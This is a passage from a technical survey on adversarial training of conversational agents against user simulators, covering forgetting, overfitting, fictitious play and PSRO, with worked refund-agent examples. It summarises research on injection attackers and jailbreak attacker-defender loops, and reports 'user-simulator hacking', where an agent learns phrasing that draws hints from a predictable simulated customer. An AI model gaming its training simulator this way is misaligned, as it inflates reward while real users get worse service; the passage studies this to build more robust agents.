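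This works only because the toy agent has a spare weight. If a fraudster and an honest customer write the same words, w is the only weight that matters, and the penalty only controls how much of the new skill is given up to keep the old one. Chaudhry and his co-authors call the failure to learn a new task "intransigence" and measure it as the gap between the model and one trained on all the data together. They observe that methods that forget less usually also learn less. Their experiments used images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, so we can't infer from them how large the benefit would be for a conversational agent.

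Smaller updates slow the drift, but in the toy model, halving the learning rate only doubles the number of updates needed to reach 88% on B, and the agent still ends up at 73% on A. Limiting the size of each update has the same problem, because many small moves in one direction add up. Stopping earlier does help, because the last few points gained on B lower performance on A so much.

Some trainers freeze the original model and train a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter. *CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) updates a defender against injection attacks this way, partly to limit forgetting in the base model. Removing the adapter restores the original model. But every round trains the same adapter, so later rounds can still overwrite a defence learned in an earlier one.

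CoDeL also reserves a quarter of its training prompts for ordinary tasks, which keep the agent practised at using its tools and finishing the job. Because these tasks contain no attacks, they can't preserve a defence against an old one. They might even weaken a refund agent's defence, since if most ordinary customers have valid claims, their conversations push w upwards as B did.

### CoEvolve: turning forgotten tasks into new ones

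Penalties and smaller updates act on every skill without checking which ones are deteriorating. *CoEvolve* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looks for deteriorating skills and trains agents on them. The agents complete tasks through tool calls, such as finding information in a music app or moving files. The system has no adversary and accepts only tasks that its checks suggest an agent can make progress on.

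The training set starts with about 100 tasks that a larger language model has generated by exploring the environment. The agent trains with GRPO for 120 steps. Every ten steps, the system does the following:

1. It searches the agent's recent attempts for three warning signs. A "forgetting signal" is an attempt that scores below 0.5 on a task where a recent attempt scored at least 0.5. A "boundary signal" is a group of attempts at one task in which some succeed and others fail. A "rare signal" is a sequence of actions that the agent seldom uses.
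2. The larger model reads the flagged attempt, summarises what went wrong, and explores the environment again with that weakness in mind.
3. It turns what it found into new tasks with solutions.
4. An agent runs each solution. The task joins the training set if the run succeeds or at least earns some reward.

On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, the success rate of an agent trained on the fixed set rose from 0.17 to 0.29 and then fell to 0.23. The success rate of an agent trained with CoEvolve rose from 0.21 to 0.35. The first agent's decline is consistent with forgetting, but overfitting to the fixed tasks could also have caused it.

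The researchers then removed one signal at a time, using the small model Qwen3-4B. Success rates in per cent were:

| | AppWorld | BFCL (multi-turn tool calls) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 35.71 | 63.00 | 49.36 |
| Without forgetting signals | 30.36 | 60.00 | 45.18 |
| Without rare signals | 33.92 | 60.50 | 47.21 |
| Without boundary signals | 33.33 | 61.00 | 47.17 |

Removing the forgetting signals lowered scores the most, by about four points on average, compared with about two for each of the others. This difference comes mainly from AppWorld, because on BFCL the three drops were within a point of one another.

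These results support generating tasks from recent failures, but they are weaker evidence about forgetting. Unreliable skills trigger the rule as well as lost ones. If it looks back over five attempts, an agent with a steady 60% success rate will trigger it on about 40% of its attempts. A higher average also doesn't show that the agent kept all its skills. CoEvolve's agent solved 16.67% of AppWorld test tasks where the ordinary GRPO agent failed, and failed on 9.53% where the ordinary agent succeeded. The two agents were trained separately, so the second figure doesn't measure forgetting, but it amounts to a third of the tasks the ordinary agent solved.

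CoEvolve never removes a task from its training set, so the agent can meet an old task again, fail it, and trigger the signal. In alternating optimization, a simulator that has dropped tactic A gives the agent no chance to fail against that tactic, so the developer would have to bring back an old simulator, or its recorded conversations, before the rule could detect a failure.

### Lifelong Safety Alignment: were later defenders tested on earlier attacks?

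Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, ran two rounds in which an attacker disguised harmful requests and a defender had to refuse them. Each attack was a single message, without tools. The attacker, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, started with strategies that GPT-4o had extracted from ten research papers. It then studied its failures, tried new strategies, and trained on its successes. The defender, an 8-billion-parameter model that already had strong protection, learned to refuse the attacks that had worked. Its training also included 20,000 ordinary conversations to keep it helpful.

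To reduce forgetting, Wang et al. retrained the defender from its original weights in each round, on all the successful attacks collected so far. Drift therefore can't build up from one defender to the next, but retraining takes more compute as the collection grows.

They tested the models on 100 new harmful goals with eight attempts at each, and counted a goal as lost if any attempt succeeded. The attack success rates form an incomplete cross-play table:

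| | Attacker 0 | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender 0 | 55% | 73% | not reported |
| Defender 1 | not reported | 4% | 9% |
| Defender 2 | not reported | not reported | 7% |

Measuring forgetting requires defender 2's result against attacker 1, which Wang and colleagues don't report. Defender 1 stopped that attacker on 96 of the 100 goals, but we can't calculate F without the figure for defender 2. The gain from 9% to 7% against attacker 2 is smaller than the standard error of either figure. Later experiments with the injection system CoER tested an agent against several past attackers, as the section on choosing past opponents describes.

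They did retest all three defenders on six published types of attack. The original defender was weakest against one that hides the request in computer code, which succeeded 68.5% of the time. That attack never succeeded against defender 1 or 2, and none of the six succeeded against defender 2. This is good evidence that the defender kept its resistance to familiar attacks. But the attacker's starting strategies came from the same papers as most of these attacks, and the retest left out the attacks that attacker 1 invented.

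The attacker's own progress is easier to follow, because the researchers also tested it on a separate protected model that took no part in the training. Its success rate there rose from 39% to 57% and then 60%. These scores are comparable across stages because this model stayed fixed while the defender changed. They show that the attacker kept its general ability, though it could still have lost particular strategies.

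Wang and co-authors warn that more than two rounds might cause catastrophic forgetting, despite the retraining. Researchers could test this by running more rounds, saving every attacker, and trying each new defender against all of them.

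## Overfitting to one opponent

An agent overfits to an opponent when some of what it learns works only on that opponent. The sign is a gap between two scores:

gap = success against the training opponent − average success against opponents it never trained on.

Opponents differ in difficulty, so an agent's success with simulated users can differ from its success with real ones before any training. *MIMESIS* tested the same GPT-5.5 agent with different customers on τ-bench. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people, and in 82.4% to 84.4% when one of three leading commercial models played the customer. The agent didn't change, so the gap of about 20 points comes from how easy the simulated customers were. With two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, the agent's success was 16.0 and 14.9 points lower than with real people.

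It is therefore better to compare how much the agent gains on each side. Here are some invented figures:

| | Training simulator | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 45% |
| After training | 85% | 50% |

The final gap is 35 points, but 15 of them existed before training. Training added 25 points against the simulator and 5 against unseen users, so 20 points of the gain did not transfer. Training would have done harm if the score with unseen users had fallen below its initial 45%.

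### Telling it apart from forgetting and cycling

Overfitting differs from forgetting in that the agent may never have learned the skill it lacks. Scoring every saved checkpoint against the same unseen simulator helps to tell the two apart. A score that stays low throughout points to overfitting. If the score rises and then falls, the agent has also lost some of what it learned. If it falls from the start, training has eroded a skill the agent began with, as in the toy model with three weights.

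An agent can overfit to a frozen simulator, but it can't cycle with one, because cycling requires an opponent that changes. In the refund loop, the two problems occur together. Each specialist policy scores 0.9 against the current tactic and averages 0.4 against the other two, a gap of 0.5 at every stage.

An agent that overfits to a frozen simulator stays overfitted for as long as it trains against that simulator, because nothing in training penalises the narrow strategy. With alternating optimization, the next simulator can find the weakness and the agent can then repair it, though the agent may lose an older defence. But a simulator trained to make the agent fail is rewarded for concentrating on whichever tactic currently works best, so within a single round it may be less varied than an ordinary simulator not trained to attack.

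### Why a repetitive simulator produces a narrow agent

Yu and colleagues trace the problem to what they call simulator collapse. A language model is "mode-collapsed" when it keeps giving a few typical answers although many others would be reasonable. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) reports that a model asked to name a US state repeatedly answered California or Texas. A model told to play a customer can likewise keep playing the same few typical customers. The agent then learns whatever works on them, and this transfers poorly to other simulators and to people.

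Yu et al. support this with a formal analysis. The refund table is enough to show the basic logic. Suppose that real customers use the three tactics equally often, while a frozen simulator uses tactic A with probability p and splits the rest evenly between B and C. The strict policy a1 then has a training score of

0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.5p,

and the balanced policy a4 scores 0.8 whatever p is. Training prefers a1 once p exceeds 0.8. At p = 0.9, a1 gets 0.85 in training but only 0.57 with real customers, where a4 would still get 0.8. A developer watching the reward would choose the worse agent.

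This also suggests that a simulator doesn't have to match real customers exactly. In this example, it only needs to use the other two tactics more than a fifth of the time. An agent that recognises each tactic and adapts to it could need even less, since it wouldn't have to handle A worse in order to handle B and C, but it would still need enough practice with the rare tactics to learn them.

Long conversations make the mismatch worse. Suppose that at each turn, the probability of any set of replies differs by at most ε between the simulator and a real customer. A standard argument shows that the agent's success rates with the two can then differ by up to n × ε over n turns. With ε = 0.05, the limit is 5 percentage points after one turn and 50 after ten. This is a worst case, but small differences accumulate because each reply changes what the agent reads next.

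### Verbalized Sampling and Co-Training

Yu and colleagues propose two remedies. One, Verbalized Sampling, does not change the simulator's weights. At each turn, the simulator writes several possible replies with a probability for each, and the program draws one. For instance, a simulated customer asked for an order number might list giving the number (0.6), giving half of it (0.2), not knowing where to look (0.15) and asking why the agent needs it (0.05). A simulator that wrote its reply directly would probably give the number nearly every time.

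The probabilities a model writes out may not be accurate, but there is some evidence that they are useful. In the US states example, Claude Sonnet 4's probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to the frequencies in a large sample of pretraining text, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.12. In the same paper's simulated conversations, where one person asks another to donate to charity, Verbalized Sampling brought the distribution of donations much closer to what people gave. The simulated donors also resisted and changed their minds more realistically.

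Co-Training, the other remedy, trains the agent against a population of simulators that are also being trained, so no single simulator's typical behaviour dominates what the agent encounters.

Yu et al. tested both methods on Persuasion for Good, which uses the charity task; τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that adds telephone support; and CooperBench, a test of cooperation. Against simulators held out from training, Verbalized Sampling improved success by up to 9% over training with a single simulator, and Co-Training by up to 14%, though typical gains may be smaller. A study with real users found a similar improvement. This result matters more because the held-out simulators are also language models and may share habits with the ones used in training. Both methods also preserved the variety in the agent's behaviour, which shrank when it trained with one simulator.

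Unlike an archive, a population of this kind gets its variety from simulators that exist at the same time and keep changing. If they all stop making unjustified demands, the agent stops practising its refusals, just as it would with one simulator. To prevent that, the trainer would also have to keep frozen copies of the simulators. Yu and colleagues offer Co-Training as protection against overfitting to one simulator's typical behaviour, but their results are not evidence that it prevents forgetting.

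### Simulator temperature in LOGIGEN

An easier way to vary a simulator is to raise its temperature T, which controls how often a language model picks less likely words. The model raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If two words have probabilities of 60% and 40% at T = 1, the model picks the likelier one about 98% of the time at T = 0.1, so the simulator says almost the same thing in every conversation.

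*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu et al., 2026) compares agents trained with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated customer at temperatures of 0.1 and 1. It generates customer service tasks with a database that enforces the company's rules, and the agent earns reward by bringing the database closer to the correct final state. The agent trained at T = 0.1 reached higher rewards sooner, but its performance on τ²-bench deteriorated, while the T = 1 agent's did not. Zeng and colleagues call this "user-simulator hacking" and suggest that an agent can learn which phrasing draws extra hints or favourable answers from a predictable customer.

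The agent trained at T = 0.1 got worse on the benchmark while its reward was better, which is evidence of overfitting. The faster rise in reward isn't enough to show hacking, because an agent that wasn't hacking would also learn faster at T = 0.1. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, and with a predictable customer the differences between attempts depend mostly on what the agent did. A varied customer makes learning noisier because some attempts score well only because the customer happened to be easy.

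Setting the temperature to 1 is a limited remedy because it only restores the model's own distribution, which may already be collapsed. LOGIGEN's main results don't rule out this problem. Its best agent succeeded on 79.5% of τ²-bench tasks, up from 40.7% for the untrained model, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in that test too. Several of the competing agents faced GPT-4.1 instead.

### What controlled comparisons show about transfer

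*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, and changed only the simulator. The tasks were everyday chatbot requests, with no tools and no adversary. Two judge models scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and the average was the GRPO reward.

The four user simulators all used the same 14-billion-parameter model. Three were instructed to play a user. One of these invented the whole conversation, one began with a real person's opening message, and one received a persona, such as an impatient user. The fourth was trained on the messages people wrote in WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots.

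The researchers then tested the assistants on WildBench, which has 1,024 real conversations, each with a checklist for judging the next reply. Judge models different from those used in training scored the replies, so an assistant couldn't benefit from having learned what the training judges scored highly.

| Training simulator | Checklist items satisfied | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
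| None | 51.1% | – |
| Role-play throughout | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play after a real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 61.5% | 68.4% |

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) similarly found that reinforcement learning with either a prompted or a trained simulator improved an assistant on WildBench. But users may not notice a benchmark gain. In Suh and colleagues' study with 283 participants, the assistant trained with the simplest role-player won only 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained one, although its reward had risen during training. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% (±3.8 points).

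The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also coped with role-players it had never seen, while assistants trained with role-players did much worse when they met the fine-tuned simulator. Increasing the role-player's size from 14 billion to 32 billion parameters barely changed the assistant's win rate against the untrained assistant, whereas the same change to the fine-tuned simulator raised it from 68.4% to 75.0%.

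The differences between simulators were large in creative writing (12.9 points on the checklist), role-playing and editing, but not statistically significant in mathematics and coding. Suh et al. suggest that tasks with a correct answer depend more on problem-solving than on dealing with the user. Customer service depends on both, because the database has one correct final state but the agent often has to get the details from the customer first.

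MIMESIS extends the comparison to eight interactive environments. Its simulator also learned 13 awkward behaviours of real users, such as changing the requirements halfway through or not answering a clarifying question. Agents trained with it beat agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the customer when tested on nine simulators that neither group had trained with, and they did so on all nine. The researchers then added coaching notes based on the simulator's private reasoning. This could have made the agent overfit more to that simulator, but it improved results further with all nine unseen simulators.

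These results don't show how much of the benefit comes from realism and how much from variety. Suh and colleagues got part of the improvement from personas, which add variety without human data. Fine-tuning on real users gave more, but it changes both realism and variety. The distinction matters because adversarial training can produce varied behaviour that no customer would show. Neither study rewarded a simulator for making the agent fail, so they don't show how well defences learned against a hostile simulator transfer.

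### Training a new opponent against the frozen agent

Testing an agent against unseen simulators measures how it handles other users, but doesn't target its weaknesses. In the refund table, policy a1 scores 0.6 against an unseen simulator that digresses, which looks tolerable. A simulator trained against a1 would learn to make muddled but valid claims, lowering a1's score to 0.2. Policy a4 would still score 0.8 against a simulator trained against it.

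This stricter test runs as follows.

1. Freeze the agent.
2. Start a new opponent from a model that took no part in the agent's training.
3. Train it to make the frozen agent fail, with a fixed budget of conversations and updates.
4. Score the agent against the finished opponent on new tasks.
5. Repeat from several starting points and keep the lowest score, confirming it on another set of conversations.
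6. Give a comparison agent, such as the untrained model, the same treatment.

A low score against the trained opponent proves that the agent has a weakness, but a high score may mean that the opponent's training failed to find one. The opponent may never start learning, because GRPO provides no training signal from a group of attempts if the agent succeeds in all of them. Starting with an opponent that already beats a weaker agent helps, though taking that opponent from the agent's own training would make the test less independent.

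For user simulators, the test also needs a validity check like the one in Sharma et al.'s automatic search, which is a lighter version of the test because it does not change the simulator's weights. CoER's developers trained a fresh injection attacker, and the section on choosing past opponents reports the results.

The best-known example comes from Go, where programs such as KataGo learn mainly by playing against themselves, so the opponent tends to share the program's blind spots. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The attack also worked on other strong programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

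Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: training on positions built by hand to show the weakness, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different kind of neural network. Some of the defended programs resisted known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the original, in which stones form a large ring on the board. Even repeated rounds of training taught the programs to resist particular versions of the attack without removing the weakness.

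A language-model agent may be easier to defend than a Go program because it can decline a doubtful request or pass it to a person. But an agent that resists every opponent from its own training may still fail against a new one, as some of Tseng and colleagues' Go programs did.

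## Fictitious play and training against mixtures

In the refund loop, each side answers only the other's latest strategy. In fictitious play, each side instead answers the average of everything the other has played so far. George W. Brown proposed the method in a 1949 report for the RAND Corporation and published it in 1951 as a way to compute the value of a zero-sum game. After t rounds, the agent's opponent is

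(1/t) × tactic 1 + (1/t) × tactic 2 + … + (1/t) × tactic t.

In practice, a program draws one of the t past tactics at random for each conversation, so each customer the agent meets uses a single tactic. The simulator likewise looks for the tactic that does best against a random draw from the agent's past policies. Berger (2007) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown had the two players take turns updating, as in alternating optimization, while later game theorists have almost always studied a version in which both players update at the same time.

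### The refund agent against its past customers

Suppose the simulator still responds to the latest agent, but the agent now trains against an equal mixture of all the tactics the simulator has used since the run began. The agent starts with the strict policy a1, and the store of past tactics is empty.

The simulator's best answer to a1 is B, so the store holds {B} and the agent moves to a2. The simulator answers a2 with C, and the store becomes {B, C}. The agent's options are now:

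| | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| a2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| a3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| a4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The agent chooses a4, and the loop ends because no tactic pushes a4 below 0.8. In the original loop, the agent trained against C alone at this point and chose a3, which scores 0.9 against C.

This holds only if no tactic makes up too much of the mixture. Against shares p_A, p_B and p_C of the three tactics, a1 scores 0.9p_A + 0.2p_B + 0.6p_C. For a given share of A, a1 does best when the rest of the mixture is C, and it then scores 0.6 + 0.3p_A. That exceeds a4's score of 0.8 only when p_A is more than two thirds. If the rest is B, p_A has to exceed six sevenths. The table is symmetrical, so the same limits apply to a2 with B and to a3 with C. In this example, a developer could therefore give the newest simulator up to two thirds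 of the training conversations without drawing the agent away from a4.

The simulator can still make the agent relapse by repeating B. Every tactic does equally well against a4, so the simulator can keep choosing B. After six more rounds of B, the store holds seven Bs and one C, a2 scores 0.81 against it, and the agent switches to a2. The simulator answers with C, which brings the agent back to a4. If the simulator then returns to B, the agent relapses every seventh round. In full fictitious play, the simulator also responds to the agent's average. Once that average contains some a2, the simulator does better with C than with B, so the mixture no longer drifts towards B.

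### The average converges, not the latest policy

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that fictitious play solves every zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies. At every round, the value of the game lies between the worst-case score of the agent's averaged policy and the best score any policy could get against the simulator's averaged tactics, and both scores approach that value as play continues. The theorem covers both turn-taking and simultaneous updates, and Robinson noted that turn-taking seemed faster in numerical examples.

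The theorem does not promise that the latest policy becomes any good. We can see this by removing a4 from the refund table and running full fictitious play, with ties going to the earlier letter or number:

| Round | Agent's policy | Simulator's tactic | Worst case of latest policy | Worst case of averaged policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1 | B | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 2 | a2 | C | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 3 | a3 | A | 0.2 | 0.57 |
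| 4 | a1 | B | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| 5 | a2 | C | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 6 | a3 | A | 0.2 | 0.57 |

The agent still cycles, and its latest policy always has a worst case of 0.2. But the average of its policies converges to the even mixture, which guarantees 0.57, the value of this smaller game. After 100 rounds the average guarantees 0.563, even though round 100 is an a1 round. A developer who ran fictitious play but deployed only the last checkpoint would lose this guarantee and be left with the 0.2 worst case.

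Convergence can also be very slow. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error after t rounds shrinks like 1/√t. Daskalakis and Pan disproved this with a simple game in which each player has n strategies and, with unfavorable tie-breaking, the error shrinks only like t^(−1/n). Halving the error takes four times as many rounds at Karlin's rate, but about 1,000 times as many in their game with ten strategies per player.

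Outside zero-sum games, even the average can fail to converge. *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (Shapley, 1964) gives an example in which each player picks 1, 2 or 3. Player I scores a point if the numbers match. Player II scores a point if their number is one below player I's, with 3 counting as below 1. Otherwise neither scores. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number with equal probability.

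If both players start at 1, player II shifts to 3, player I follows to 3, player II moves to 2, and the cycle continues. Each stretch of unchanged play eventually lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before, because new play has to outweigh a longer history before a player switches. The latest stretch then makes up about a third of all play, which is enough to keep the averages circling the equilibrium forever. Shapley's intuition was that fictitious play fails only in games that mix coordination with competition. A refund agent and a hostile customer with a valid claim have that mixture of interests.

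### Can one language model play a mixture?

If a4 doesn't exist, the solution to the refund game is a random mixture of three policies. A developer could store all three models and pick one at random for each conversation. This gives 0.57 against every tactic, but it treats customers unevenly. An honest customer with a muddled claim would get the strict model a third of the time, and that model handles such claims correctly in only 20% of cases.

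A single model can reproduce the lottery in principle. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, use a rule that applies whenever a player remembers everything it has seen and done. At each turn, the single policy weights each original policy's choice by

(the policy's share in the lottery) × (the probability that it would have acted as the player has acted so far).

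Suppose a patient policy asks a question at each turn with probability 0.8, a quick one does so with probability 0.2, and the lottery picks each with equal probability. The combined agent asks a question at its first turn half the time. If it does, the weight on the patient policy rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so the agent asks again with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A model that chose between the policies again at every turn would ask again only half the time and would behave like neither policy.

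A language model has the necessary memory as long as its context holds the whole conversation. Fine-tuning it on equal numbers of conversations from each policy should also teach it how to weight the policies, since it learns to predict each turn from everything before it. Keeping the mixture is harder, because mode collapse narrows a model's answers and further reinforcement learning against one opponent would push it to specialise again.

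The agent may not need to randomize, though. In the game that Wen and colleagues analyse, the defender sees the attack first and gains nothing by randomizing, because the text of the attack and the reply together determine the reward. But a refund agent may receive the same message from a fraudster and an honest customer. Unless it can look up the facts or pass the case to a person, it then does best by randomizing, because the simulator can exploit any fixed choice.

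### Learning the average with neural networks

Heinrich and Silver built the difference between the best response and the average into their algorithm, neural fictitious self-play. Each player has two networks and two memories:

1. At the start of a game, the player chooses its best-response network with probability 0.1 and its average network otherwise.
2. It stores what happens in the game in one memory, which keeps only recent play. The best-response network learns from this memory by reinforcement learning.
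3. If it used the best-response network, it also stores its own moves in the other memory.
4. The average network learns to imitate the moves in that second memory.

Opponents mostly face the average network, so each player learns to respond to the other's past play. The 10% of games played with the best-response network supply new training data for the average network. The second memory uses reservoir sampling, which replaces old entries at random so that the memory remains an even sample of everything ever stored in it.

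In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards, the two players' strategies approached an equilibrium. When Heinrich and Silver replaced the even sample with a window of recent moves, the average no longer covered the full history and training diverged. Progress stalled when players used the best response in half the games.

For a conversational agent, the same design would keep two sets of weights. The first would train by reinforcement learning against past simulators, and the second would only imitate conversations from every stage of the first set's training. The developer would deploy the second set. This design would take more compute than ordinary training, and the deployed agent could be mediocre. For example, without a4, it would handle only 57% of cases correctly.

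### Choosing the mixture by solving a table

An equal mixture gives weight to a tactic just because the simulator happened to use it often. The double oracle algorithm uses the equilibrium of the game so far instead. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, introduced it for a robot that must cross a building while an adversary hides sensors. An "oracle" is any procedure that finds a best response. Each side starts with a small set of strategies, and the algorithm repeats three steps:

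1. Solve the game in which both sides may use only their current sets.
2. Ask each side's oracle for the best response to the other side's equilibrium mixture, out of all possible strategies.
3. Add the new strategies to the sets. Stop if neither oracle finds an improvement.

For the full refund table, starting from a1 and A, the run looks like this:

| Round | Agent's equilibrium mixture | Simulator's equilibrium mixture | Agent's score | New strategies |
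|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1 | A | 0.90 | B |
| 2 | a1 | B | 0.20 | a2 |
| 3 | 30% a1, 70% a2 | 70% A, 30% B | 0.69 | a4, C |
| 4 | a4 | A, B and C equally | 0.80 | none |

In round 3, a4 scores 0.8 against the simulator's mixture, and the agent's mixture would score 0.32 against C. The value of the full game must lie between these scores, and the algorithm can stop when they are equal. The simulator has several equilibrium mixtures in round 4. If the solver had picked one made up mostly of C, the agent would have added a3 before stopping.

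The double oracle algorithm saves work when the equilibrium needs few strategies. Placing two sensors among 100 locations gives 4,950 combinations, and the algorithm considers only those an oracle proposes. But it can end up listing every strategy, as it must in rock, paper, scissors.

McMahan and co-authors assume that the robot can't detect the sensors, and warn that their plans are suboptimal if it can, because it could then check whether someone was watching before taking a path. In the refund table, the agent likewise can't detect the customer's tactic. An agent that recognises tactics needs an algorithm whose strategies can respond to them during the conversation.

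Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, provide this. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact oracle with reinforcement learning, so each new strategy is a trained neural network. Applied to a user simulator, one round would be:

1. Score every stored agent against every stored simulator. The result is the cross-play table, which serves as the payoff table of a small game.
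2. Apply a rule, the "meta-strategy solver", that turns the table into a mixture for each side.
3. Train a new agent, drawing a stored simulator from the mixture for each conversation. Train a new simulator against the mixture of stored agents in the same way.
4. Store both and fill in the missing cells of the table.

Earlier methods are special cases with different solvers. Suppose the store holds a1 and a2 and the tactics A and B, with B the newer:

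| Rule | Weight on A | Weight on B | Agent's best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest opponent only | 0 | 1 | a2 (0.90) |
| Fictitious play | 0.5 | 0.5 | a4 (0.80) |
| Double oracle | 0.7 | 0.3 | a4 (0.80) |

Lanctot et al. criticize fictitious play for ignoring how well the stored strategies perform. They also criticize the equilibrium because it can give a strategy no weight. The agent then gets no practice against that strategy, which is how forgetting starts. As a compromise, they give every strategy a weight of at least γ/(K + 1), where K is the number of stored strategies. With nine stored simulators and γ = 0.1, each would get at least 1% of the conversations.

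One of their solvers, projected replicator dynamics, raises a strategy's weight when it scores above the mixture's average:

change in weight = step size × weight × (its score − the mixture's average score).

If A and B start with half the weight each and the agent plays a1, A makes the agent fail 10% of the time and B 80%, an average of 45%. With a step size of 0.2, B's weight rises to 0.535 and A's falls to 0.465. Repeated steps shift weight towards whatever currently makes the agent fail more often than average, while the minimum weight keeps the others in the mixture.

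With ten agents, ten simulators and 150 real conversations per cell, the table takes 15,000 conversations to fill. Adding one more agent and one more simulator takes another 3,150. Lanctot and colleagues also offer a parallel version that estimates the mixture during training and needs no table, but it is somewhat less accurate.

### Do the conditions hold for agent training?

**Best responses are only approximate.** A training round with a limited budget rarely finds the best policy. Heinrich and Silver use a generalisation of fictitious play that still converges with approximate best responses, provided the errors shrink over time. In the refund run, one such mistake could correct itself. Against {B, C}, a3 trails a4 by only 0.05, so a noisy round could easily end at a3. The simulator would then answer with A, and against all three tactics a3 averages 0.57, far behind a4's 0.8. The problem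 is worse if reinforcement learning can't discover a4 at all, because then none of these algorithms can do better than 0.57.

**Rewards are often not zero-sum.** Robinson's theorem still applies in one common case, where the simulator's reward is the negative of the agent's reward, minus a penalty that depends only on what the simulator does. The penalty might be for withholding information that any real customer would give. Adding the penalty to the agent's reward would make the game zero-sum without changing the agent's choices, because the agent can't affect the penalty. Fictitious play therefore follows the same path as in a zero-sum game. The validity penalty used by Sharma and colleagues roughly fits this description, although an odd reply from the agent might sometimes provoke an invalid one from the simulator.

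The ARLAS rewards don't reduce to a zero-sum game in this way, so the theorem doesn't guarantee success there, though training may still succeed. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (1998) proves that, in general, fictitious play in non-zero-sum games can't converge by cycling towards an equilibrium in which both sides mix more than two strategies.

If the two sides mainly need to coordinate, a long memory can prevent them from doing so. *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* (Foster and Young, 1996) describes coordination games in which fictitious play never settles, while players who eventually forget old moves and occasionally act at random learn to coordinate. In Heinrich and Silver's competitive poker game, forgetting caused the divergence. A user simulator with partly shared interests lies somewhere between these cases, and a developer can't determine from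 either result how much history to keep.

**The set of tactics is open-ended.** Robinson's theorem requires a finite payoff table, but customers can keep inventing new tactics. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), which adapts fictitious play to repeated negotiation, notes that exact texts rarely recur, so a program can't count how often an opponent has made a given move. Storing whole simulators avoids the counting, because the program only has to sample one of them, but the stored simulators don't include tactics that nobody has found yet.

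Equal weights also mean that the agent adapts slowly to a new simulator when the store is large. After 50 rounds, a new simulator supplies only 2% of conversations, or about one in a batch of 64, even if it beats the agent every time. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that agents waste time on past opponents too weak or too strong to teach them anything. It instead samples opponents by how hard they are to beat, as the section on choosing past opponents explains.

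### Uses with language models

Scaling Inference-Time Computation applies smooth fictitious play, a variant that adds randomness to each best response so that an opponent can't exploit a predictable choice. The randomness makes the method "no-regret", meaning that over many rounds the player does nearly as well as it would have done with the best fixed choice. The method lets the negotiating model adapt to its opponent during use, without further training.

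*Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026) represents strategies as text. A language model reads all of an opponent's past policies and writes one policy to stand for an equal mixture of them, and the next best response is chosen as if this were the opponent's actual policy. The model is instructed not to pick out a single past policy or invent new tactics. This takes less computation than playing against every old policy, but the summary is a single policy and can behave differently from the mixture. For example, a summary of one customer who makes an unjustified demand and another who explains a valid claim poorly might describe a vaguely difficult customer who poses neither problem. The agent could then handle the summary well and still fail against both originals.

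Two other projects build on PSRO. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) uses it to build populations of attacking and defending language models, and *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) has language models generate interpretable policies. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses one model with its current weights as both attacker and defender instead of keeping a population, so it trains only against the newest opponent.

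None of these systems trains a tool-using agent against a hostile customer. Among systems that train tool-using agents, ARLAS uses the agent's half of fictitious play, training the agent against injection attackers drawn uniformly from all past ones.

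## Keeping every past opponent

Fictitious play needs a record of past opponents, and the simplest record keeps all of them. Researchers who evolve game-playing programs have used such archives since the 1990s. Rosin and Belew (1997), in *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution*, evolved two populations of programs that played each other at Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. A program's fitness, the score that decides whether it reproduces, came from its games against the other population. After each generation, they saved the best opponent in a "hall of fame", and later programs played these champions as well as the current opponents.

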